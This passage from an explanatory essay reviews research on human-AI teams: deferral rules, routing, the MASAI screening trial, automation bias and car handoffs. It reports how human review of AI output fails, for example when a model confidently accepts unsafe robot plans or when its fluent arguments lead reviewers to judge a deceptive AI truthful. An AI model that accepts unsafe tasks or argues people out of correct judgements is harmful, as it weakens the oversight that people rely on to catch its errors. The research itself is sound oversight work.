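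Later work extends the method to several experts. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) trains the predictor and the deferral rule together and proves consistency for a family of surrogate losses. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each answer and the accuracy of each expert separately. The older design scales all of these values together so that they add up to 100%. With five experts who are each right 80% of the time, an AI answer with a 90% chance of being right would get 0.9/5 = 18%, and each expert would get 16%. A small estimation error could reverse that order.

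### Narrowing the options instead

Deferral discards the information the AI has about a case it hands to a person. A conformal prediction set keeps some of it by giving the person a short list of answers to choose from. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) explains how to build one.

The system first runs a trained classifier on cases with known answers. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. With 99 such cases, it uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off to give a person a list of possible answers that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list for a new case contains every answer to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For a picture rated 50% deer, 30% horse, 15% dog and 5% cat, the person must choose among deer,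 horse and dog.

The person contributes to every case and never has to decide whether to trust the AI. Paat and Shen also choose which experts to consult on each picture, favouring those who would probably have picked an answer on the list even without seeing the list. In simulations based on real people's picture labels, this worked better than consulting a random group. Their method assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that the system knows how often each expert confuses one category with another.

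The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the other 10% can be concentrated in a blind spot. The classifier that learned to sort cats from dogs by colour might give a white dog a 99% probability of being a cat. The list would then contain only "cat", and a person who could plainly see a dog would not be allowed to answer "dog".

### Limits on any rule

Learning to defer requires records of how both sides did on the same cases. Making each side well calibrated and then, for example, following the more confident one isn't reliable, though it would take much less work. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the less accurate side in some situations, unless the rule practically always follows the same side.

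Thirty-five days of weather forecasts are enough to show how this happens.

| Number of days | Dev's chance of rain | Eve's chance of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Rain |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Dry |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | Dry |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Rain |

Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain on the same 35 days, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each says 90% on 30 days, of which 27 are rainy, and 40% on five days, of which two are rainy. If a probability above 50% counts as predicting rain, each is right on 30 days. They differ on six days, all of them dry. Following the more confident forecaster means predicting rain on those six days, so that rule is right on only 27 days, as is a rule that averages the two probabilities. Someone with records of both forecasters could learn that it stays dry when they differ, and would be right on 33 days.

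Calibration describes how often Dev is right when he says 90%, but not how often he is right when he says 90% and Eve says 40%. Peng and colleagues allow one exception: a calibrated forecaster who is completely certain is always safe to follow. They suggest letting one side decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. A confidence of 95% is not enough for an override, because it could be badly off in the cases where the two sides disagree.

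Each side must also be better than the other on some cases. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises results by Donahue and colleagues on rules that blend the two sides' predictions. Complementarity, where the blend outperforms either side alone, is impossible if each side's error rate is the same for every type of case, or if one side is at least as good as the other on every type.

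Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) conclude in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between human and AI errors is above a critical level, no rule based on their answers and confidence scores can beat the better of the two alone. They reason that when two very similar judges disagree, both are usually unsure, so their confidence is little help in choosing between them.

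The paper's critical value for the correlation is doubtful. The formula for it is exact only for judges who do little better than guessing. At an accuracy of 50%, it gives 0.5. At 80%, it gives 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation, yet the paper states the value as 0.8. For two equally accurate judges, the paper's proof sketch shows only that the benefit of choosing by confidence fades as the correlation approaches 1, not that it disappears at a lower correlation.

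The data are more persuasive than the formula. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Combining the two answers gained 4.2 percentage points where the correlation was below their estimated limit, but only 0.3 points above it, which could be chance. So confidence can be a good guide on some image tasks, but the researchers warn that their assumptions may not hold for overconfident language models.

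A system can also let the person decide after seeing the AI's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when this arrangement is best, assuming that people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the assisted person does best until the AI is good enough to decide alone. With a moderate overlap, the person does better without a weak AI's advice. With a large overlap, assistance is never best, so the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

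### How often a router has to be right

A router, which chooses whose answer to use, matters only in one-sided cases, where exactly one side is right. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of the committees with Sonnet, these made up 28.2% of the questions. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of all questions, so always using its answer would be correct in 55% of the one-sided cases (15.5/28.2).

A router must therefore pick correctly on more than 55% of the one-sided cases for the pair to beat Sonnet alone. If it picked at random, the pair would score 63.9%, 1.4 points below Sonnet. If it picked correctly 65% of the time, the pair would score 68.1%, 2.8 points above Sonnet.

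In general, the router has to beat

override risk / (opportunity + override risk).

The threshold rises as the AI's lead grows. It was probably about 76% in Xu and colleagues' study, where the model led by 19 points.

### The routing results of 2026

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a way of measuring confidence, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. In half of them, the people had help from an AI. For each configuration, the researchers tried several routing policies and kept whichever did best on the test questions, which biases the results upward. Even so, the selected policies scored on average 0.3 points lower than sending every question to the people or every question to the model, whichever did better.

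This comparison is demanding because a system may not know in advance which side is better on a given dataset. Some routers did slightly better than always using the AI. One simple router compared how consistent Sonnet's five attempts were with how consistent the committee's three members were. It scored 67.9% on the test questions, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle. The best result was on factual questions that call for a web search, where a router based on logistic regression scored 86.2%, against 81.2% for Sonnet and 80.4% for the committees.

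The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were wrong (AUROC 0.68 to 0.73). Handing people only the questions the AI got wrong, and all of them, would have achieved the full possible gain. But when confidence separates right from wrong answers this poorly, any group of doubtful answers includes many that are right, and people will get some of those wrong.

The detailed results show that the routers had little information to base their choices on. With Gemini, the regression router always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 errors that people would have corrected. A router with a confidence threshold sent only 54 of 3,163 questions to people and corrected 15 errors. A router that compared consistency corrected 86, but it also replaced nearly 60 right answers with wrong ones. With Sonnet, the regression router sent 83 more questions to people than the consistency router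 did. This corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

The researchers also tried routing each question by what it was about. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of human and AI strengths drawn from Xu and colleagues' study and had it assign each question to people or AI. This scored about one point worse on average than using the AI alone, with a gain of about five points on the deception questions and a loss of seven on the culture questions. The list was also hard to apply consistently. When the researchers added worked examples, the model reassigned 20 of 54 logic puzzles, labeling them careful execution when it chose people and formal reasoning when it chose AI.

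In an experiment that came closer to learning to defer, Shi and colleagues trained a router on 794 questions for which they knew whether Qwen and the human raters had been right. It sent 95.8% of the test questions to people and got only 13 more right than always using people would have. On the reasoning questions, it gave most of the truth-teller puzzles to Qwen and nearly all the caption questions to people. It got 105 of 238 right, compared with 96 for Qwen alone and 95 for people alone. However, it did not beat the better side on any single type of reasoning question, so it had mainly learned which side to use for each type.

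Xu and colleagues' best router scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a gain of about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it cannot show whether the gain was real. Their routers used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so it did not help the routers.

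### Why unanimous errors escape review

The errors that most need human review are often the least likely to get it. In a blind spot, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, so a router that measures confidence by consistency gives that answer the highest confidence score.

Sonnet accepted 39 unsafe robot tasks in all five attempts, while the committees correctly refused them. The consistency router gave Sonnet a score of 100% on these tasks. Three people who agreed with one another could only equal that score, and the router settled ties in favour of the AI, so it chose Sonnet's answer however sure the people were. The same thing happened on 18 tasks with Gemini.

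Changing the routing method did not always help. On the three safety and deception datasets, the consistency router and both versions of the content-based router all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, this overlap was only 3% to 4%.

Agreement among people can also mislead a router. On some logic puzzles, two of the three people on the committee wrongly answered "unknown, unknown, unknown". Sonnet gave the right answer, but less consistently, so the router chose the people.

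A trained estimator can predict whether a model's answer is right better than counting how often the model repeats it. Shi and colleagues trained an estimator that reads Qwen's reasoning. They tested it on transcripts of AI agents, where Qwen gave five identical answers 62% of the time. The estimator had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for counting repeated answers.

On the unsafe robot tasks, this estimator captured 59 of 63 available corrections, while an alternative method captured 30. But it also caused 16 unnecessary refusals of safe tasks, compared with seven for the alternative, and sent 96% of all the robot questions to people. A system that asks people nearly every time will catch most of the AI's confident errors, but it saves people very little work.

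A cheaper safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the system's confident answers. A 5% sample would catch only about 5% of the errors in a blind spot, but a recurring type of error would eventually show up in it, and the system could then start sending similar cases to people.

### Where allocation works: breast screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed a system called CoDoC for deciding between a diagnostic AI and a clinician. Without looking at the scan, it uses past cases to learn whether the AI or clinicians were more reliable at each level of the AI's score. This avoids the main flaw of a simple confidence threshold. On past cases from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two readers assess each case and a further review settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and would have reduced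 clinicians' workload by 66%. Because these were past cases, CoDoC's choices did not affect anyone's care.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a different kind of allocation on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

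This follows the logic of the deferral rule, because a second reading costs about the same for every mammogram but is worth more when cancer is more likely.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

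The detection rates come from an earlier analysis summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. The AI group had 82 and the standard group had 93. This difference could easily be chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the preset margin of 20%. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

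Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of clinical benefit.

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. It does not prove complementarity in the strict sense, which would require them to do better than the AI alone as well, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. It also cannot separate the effect of allocating the second reading from the effect of marking suspicious areas.

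Screening also has advantages over the tasks on which the language-model routers struggled. The question hardly changes from one mammogram to the next, so a rule that worked last year will probably still work this year. Shi and colleagues' routers had to apply one rule to eight very different datasets, including two they weren't trained on. Rescaling brought the models' average confidence to within 4 to 9 points of their accuracy across all the questions, but the typical gap within a single dataset was still 14 to 18 points.

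Screening programmes also learn what happened to their patients. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area was cancer, and two years of follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. These outcomes provide the joint records that Peng and colleagues show are necessary. For many judgements about AI behaviour, such as whether a message is deceptive, no later event settles who was right.

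The people also differed, since MASAI used breast radiologists while the language-model studies relied mainly on crowd workers. A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, however low its risk score, so a person still saw the cases the AI got confidently wrong. That matters because the score misses some cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single radiologist.

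England is now testing AI in screening on a larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

Even a stable task needs occasional rechecking, because the software changes. A newer version of the MASAI software was better at flagging cancers that screening already finds, giving 93.5% of them its top score. But it was no better at flagging interval cancers, which screening misses. It gave 44.5% of those its top score, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

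## Does showing people the AI's answer help them catch its errors?

Routing uses answers that the person and the AI reached separately, but many reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own. The radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, read scans on which the software had already marked suspicious areas. The AI's answer gives a reviewer something to check and may draw her attention to things she would have missed. But if it also leads her to accept errors she would have caught alone, she becomes a worse safeguard against the AI's errors, even if her overall accuracy goes up.

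When Shi and colleagues gave people help from an AI, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

### Two kinds of help

The suggestions method, which the researchers call Top-N assistance, is designed to avoid simply telling people the AI's answer. Sonnet offers up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each, and the person then gives her own answer. The interface shuffles the candidates and hides Sonnet's confidence so that she can't just take the one Sonnet ranked first.

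In the subtask method, Gemini breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each several times. When most of its answers to a smaller question agree, it fills in that answer as a suggestion, which the person can edit. The person answers the rest. Gemini then either breaks up whatever is still unresolved or combines the answers into a final one for the person to review. This should focus the person's effort on the questions where Gemini's answers disagree.

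The table compares committees of three people with and without this help, across all 3,957 questions.

| Committee | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

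Sonnet got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Committees answered 127 of those correctly when unassisted, but only 71 when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. The assisted committees made up most of the difference on questions Sonnet got right, answering 546 correctly instead of 498. Those 48 extra correct answers add nothing to a system that already has Sonnet's answers, while the 56 lost corrections lower the best score it could reach. If the system always picked the right answer whenever Sonnet or the committee had it, it would score 78.0% with unassisted committees and about 72% with assisted ones. For Gemini, the best possible score fell from 76.6% to about 71%.

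When a router chose between the model and individual raters by comparing their confidence, most of the benefit of assistance disappeared, because the router was already using the model's answer on 60% to 70% of questions. Even with routing, the suggestions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on questions the model got wrong. The subtask method lowered it by 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. But people who used that method also reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often.

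### Right answers that people passed over

The suggestions method often showed people the right answer, which they then rejected. The deception questions in Liar's Bench and the reply preferences in Attune have only two possible answers, so if Sonnet's top answer is wrong, the other must be right. When Sonnet listed both and its top answer was wrong, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. As a rough comparison, unassisted committees were right on about 28% and 36% of Sonnet's errors on these datasets.

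People could not see Sonnet's ranking, so its arguments probably persuaded them. In one Liar's Bench conversation, a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic. The AI chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male, and then said in a second message that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone judged the second message deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included that reading and an argument that the AI had truthfully said it didn't know. Two of the three people who saw both wrongly accepted the argument that the AI was truthful.

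With the subtask method, people mostly reviewed Gemini's answers. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. Its answers could influence people's judgments. For the pair of replies where the user preferred the one about a movie, Gemini answered that the movie was an irrelevant reference and that the other reply was better overall. Unlike the three people who had worked alone, all three assisted people agreed. They couldn't see the earlier conversation, so they may have reasoned well from what they had.

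Breaking a question into parts can even hide a right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini had identified the right director, but the method showed people only some of its intermediate facts. Three people each started from a different one of these facts and arrived at a different wrong director.

### How much of the change comes from assistance?

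Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the help. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people answered the robot questions unassisted, so one unusually careful rater could have shifted the result.

Two data-handling errors had a surprisingly large effect on the results. For one dataset, the unassisted data initially included answers from an earlier round, so each question had about seven answers instead of three. This made assistance look worse than it was, because larger committees vote more accurately. On the culture questions, the program that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ones because of their formatting, which made the subtask method look better. The researchers corrected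 both errors, but similar ones could easily go unnoticed in other studies.

Each method also used a different model, so the study cannot show which method is better. Neither assistant could search the web, although the standalone models in the comparison did so for questions about facts and culture. On the factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet was answering from memory when it needed to search, so this result mostly shows that people will accept poor advice. The lack of search does not explain the results for deception and reply preferences, because the standalone models didn't search for those either.

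### Gains that came from agreeing

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Average individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own accuracy.

Most of that gain came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the model was wrong, it went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. In Shi and colleagues' study, people got worse when the model was wrong. One likely reason they didn't here is that people seldom got these hard questions right alone, so they had few right answers to lose.

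People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. When the model was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the advice were right 28.9% of the time.

The researchers also looked for questions on which the majority's answer differed between assisted and unassisted people. On 24 of the 191 low-confidence questions, assisted people adopted a correct suggestion where unassisted people had been wrong. On 15, both suggestions were wrong, and assisted people gave a wrong answer where unassisted people had been right. On 20 questions, people failed to adopt a correct suggestion. When the right answer was the second suggestion, they seem to have fixed on the first and discounted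 the second.

Xu and colleagues explain these results by how much effort it takes to check a suggestion. When the answer lies somewhere in a long story, a reader with a suggestion knows what to look for and can confirm it in a minute. But checking a suggested answer to a long nested logical expression takes as much work as evaluating the expression. A careful person who might have solved it alone can now skip that work by accepting the suggestion.

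In their version of the subtask method, GPT-5-mini assembled the final answers itself and got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. It had broken each conversation into questions about the surface topic, such as gardening, and none of these covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question, and Shi's version did not fail this way. On SHADE-Arena, committees using it scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% alone.

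### Automation bias

Following an AI's advice is often sensible, for example when a person has no idea about a case and knows that the AI is usually right, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. Following a wrong recommendation is automation bias only if there was other evidence against it. Shi and colleagues trace the research on automation bias to work by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues in the late 1990s, including a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits. That work describes operators deferring to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgement.

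Sensible trust in an AI would also lower people's accuracy on its errors, so a drop doesn't prove automation bias. Better evidence comes from tasks that people do well alone, with all the information they need in front of them. Unassisted committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed, unsafe plans for household robots, compared with 81.2% when they had Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% when they had Gemini's subtasks. The danger was always in the text of the plan. Accuracy on the safe plans rose, so some of the drop may reflect a greater willingness to accept plans in general.

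Three people working alone judged the trading agent's merger report honest, with confidences of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others, who saw Sonnet's arguments on both sides, called the report deceptive but doubted their answer, with confidences of 50%, 25% and 50%. Sonnet's own confidence was low enough that a threshold router would have sent the question to a person, but that person would have corrected Sonnet's error only if she hadn't seen its advice.

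People may follow advice because checking it takes effort. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people who over-rely on AI are often making a rational trade-off between that effort and the benefits of checking. Shi and colleagues, for example, paid raters $15 for a session that they expected to take an hour. A rater who accepts plausible suggestions without checking them can finish early and earn more per hour.

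Professionals have more at stake, but their incentives can also favour agreeing with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient.

### Counting the same evidence twice

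A person can also misuse good advice without deferring to it. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

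Now suppose the AI has looked at the same X-ray and always reaches the same conclusion as the doctor. Its flag adds nothing, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will believe that it is 83%. This is correlation neglect, the mistake at the centre of Amin and colleagues' model. In the model,

gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

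The value of the new information is how much a perfect reasoner could reduce the expected error by adding the AI's answer to what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the real person falls short of that perfect reasoner. If the penalty is larger than the value, seeing the AI's answer increases the person's expected error.

The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. For example, a valuer might estimate house prices from 16 recent sales, each of which adds 0.25 to precision. Her own evidence then has a precision of 4, and general knowledge of the area adds 1. An AI bases its estimate on four sales, which gives it a precision of 1, but she has already used three of them. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, here 0.75.

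She sees only the AI's estimate, and she treats its four sales as new. Her expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λ × (AI's precision)/T²,

where T is the total precision she believes she has: 1 for general knowledge, plus 4 for her own evidence, plus the AI's precision. The first term is the error she would have if all the evidence really were separate, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Alone, her expected squared error is 1/5 = 0.200. With the AI's estimate, it is 1/6 + 1.5/36 = 0.208, so the advice has made her slightly worse. The table adds two stronger AIs with the same overlap.

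| Sales the AI used | Already known to the valuer | Value of new information | Misuse penalty | Error, valuer with AI | Error, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.175 | 0.167 |

The AI that used 16 sales helps her because its estimate includes four sales she hasn't seen. The penalty is also lowest here. She gives the two estimates equal weight, which is right because they are equally precise. An AI that used 20 sales still helps her, but its estimate alone would be more accurate than the two combined.

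In this example, assistance starts to help when the AI's precision exceeds 2.5, and the AI alone does best above about 4.6. If the overlap were below 0.5, even a weak AI would help. If it were above 0.9, the assisted valuer would not be the best choice at any level of AI precision. A perfect reasoner could always gain something from combining the two estimates, so the AI eventually does better alone only because the valuer misuses its advice.

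Better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new version draws more evidence from the same pool, about the same share of it will be familiar to the person. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. In the example, an AI that had studied only the sales she hadn't seen would share no evidence with her, so her assumption of independence would no longer be mistaken.

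The model assumes that people know exactly how precise each source is and go wrong only by treating the sources as separate. Real people also trust AI too much or too little, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work. The model also describes average error, so it doesn't show whether the valuer would catch the AI's worst mistakes.

Seeing an AI's predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, according to Amin and colleagues, who cite experiments in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). Amin and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists imperfectly combining the predictions with their own information, and count the study as evidence of correlation neglect.

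### Evidence without a verdict

If the AI's conclusion misleads people, one remedy is to show them what it found without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by asking people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and given a verdict with a confidence score.

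The researchers split their raters into ten groups. One group worked unassisted, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where only 60.5% of its verdicts were right.

Search results with selected quotations worked best and were the only kind of help that significantly improved people's accuracy over all 280 sentences. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

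Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, raising accuracy to 86%. But when the verdict was wrong, people did significantly worse than people working alone, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The pattern in Shi and colleagues' observational data therefore also appears in an experiment with separate groups drawn from the same pool.

Quotations can help a reader even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a newspaper report that it opened in 1934 but still judges the sentence "accurate." That verdict alone would mislead a reader, but the quotation would let her see the error. The selection of quotations seems to matter too, because a group that saw only the raw search results did no better than the unassisted group.

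Jain and colleagues then combined this help with routing. They used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people shown quotations when it was low. This scored 91.3% on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% for the same routing with unassisted people. The result shows complementarity on a task where the AI is better than people overall.

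I would treat the two-point gain from the quotations with some caution. The researchers let people from earlier rounds join the assisted round, so some of them had more practice than the unassisted raters they were compared with. The researchers also set the confidence threshold for routing using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

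A larger gap is that the quotations were tested on sentences where the AI was unsure. Its blind spots are more likely to be among the sentences it was confident about, where a biased search might find only quotations that support the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing evidence-based help on errors the AI makes confidently.

### Explanations, confidence scores and debate

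Explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, as Shi and colleagues note, citing work by Bansal and colleagues. This can happen even though people can check the reasoning. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so a fluent argument is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem either. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the interface labeled some verdicts as low confidence, with a figure such as 65%. People who saw a wrong verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than people working alone. People who saw only the wrong verdict also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

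Another group saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Seeing both kept wrong verdicts from doing significant harm, but it also removed the benefit of right ones. The two arguments together were twice as long as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading. They had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better debate might work.

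### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The simplest way is to make them answer first. Jain and colleagues, citing Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), report that this can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues also propose it but didn't test it, so it is unclear how many of the lost corrections it would save on their tasks.

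A clear advantage of having people answer first is that the system can record their answer before the AI's advice influences it. A router can then use that first answer even if the person later switches to the AI's. In the comparison with Sonnet, this would keep all 127 corrections per 1,000 questions available, although the router would still have to identify them.

One drawback is that the person has to do the whole task before getting any help, so the AI can't save her the work of searching a long document. Another is that she may become attached to her first answer. Xu and colleagues saw something like this in some of their reading questions, where people seemed to have formed a strong opinion on first reading and then ignored a correct suggestion.

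### Practice and training

Practice made people better at fact-checking and made the AI's help less useful. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing raters quotations no longer gave a significant benefit on the low-confidence sentences. Showing them the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy.

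This makes sense if the practised raters had learned to find the evidence themselves. The quotations would then have given them little new information, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The result also means that a successful trial with beginners may not predict how the tool will work for experienced staff. An organisation that introduces one would need to test it again after its reviewers have used it for a while.

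Practice at a task is different from training in when to trust the AI. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that complementarity is more likely when people learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses as well as their own. For example, a reviewer could learn that Sonnet tends to accept unsafe household tasks, but this training would need updating whenever the model changed.

### When assistance is worth having

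Whether AI assistance helps depends partly on what would happen without it. If a person must make the decision anyway, every additional right answer is a benefit, including those she gets by copying the AI. But if the organisation could use the AI's answer directly, the person helps only where she improves on it.

On the 58 test questions about differences between groups in law and medicine, committees scored 37.9% alone, 69.0% with Sonnet's suggestions and 72.4% with Gemini's subtasks. That is a large improvement for someone who has to answer such questions herself. But the assisted committees did no better than the models helping them, since Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini alone scored 72.4%.

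The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found the same split on average. According to Jain and colleagues, it also found that complementarity was more likely when people were better than the AI to begin with, or when the AI did only part of the task. The experiments involved older systems, but both conditions fit the newer results. For instance, Jain and colleagues had the AI find quotations and people make the judgement, on sentences where people were already more accurate than the AI.

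Shi and colleagues' subtask method may even have achieved slight complementarity. On the 3,163 test questions, with three people per question, committees that used it scored 66.5%, compared with 64.6% for unassisted committees and 64.9% for Gemini alone. The comparison with unassisted committees is still observational, and Sonnet alone scored slightly higher than the committees using the method, at 67.0%. But if a committee had to give the final answer and Gemini was the only model available, the subtask method would look worthwhile, despite the corrections it lost.

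AI assistance can also help people in real jobs. Amin and colleagues cite improvements in medical imaging and in a large deployment in customer-service call centres. The aim in those settings is mainly to help people do their own work well, and catching the AI's errors is only part of that.

Advice can even make people more alert. In six deceptive conversations in Xu and colleagues' study, people with AI assistance accepted the AI's correct answer, which unassisted people had missed. The researchers think the AI's warning made people look again at behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. Such a warning gives people something specific to check, while being told that everything is fine gives them a reason to stop looking.

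## What goes wrong while control is changing hands?

The rules for deciding who should answer assume that both sides are ready to answer, which may not be true of the person. A driver who is reading a message while her car drives itself may know what an ambulance means but not be ready to take the wheel in the next two seconds. She has to notice that the car needs her, look up, work out what is happening, and then steer or brake. If there isn't time for that, it may be safer to let the car act immediately, even though its judgement is worse than hers.

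The simulated driver in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments had no such delay. Control could pass to her at any step, and she acted immediately.

### The steps of a handoff

A handoff from a car to its driver has five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The car detects roadworks it can't handle | It doesn't recognise them and drives on |
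| Alert | It sounds a chime and shows a message | She misses the alert, or it doesn't tell her what is wrong |
| Regaining awareness | She looks up and sees which lane is closed | She sees the cones but not the truck beside her |
| Action | She slows down and changes lane | She acts too late, or swerves |
| Confirmation | She and the car both register that she is driving | Each leaves the driving to the other, or both steer at once |

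Blind spots often cause a failure at the first step. Breaking Defense, a US defence news site, describes the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016. The car apparently could not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, so it didn't brake. Nothing set off an alarm, so a louder one would not have helped. The driver, Joshua Brown, didn't brake either. He habitually drove with his hands off the wheel, and a few weeks earlier he had posted a video of Autopilot saving him from a possible collision with a truck.

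### A time budget at motorway speed

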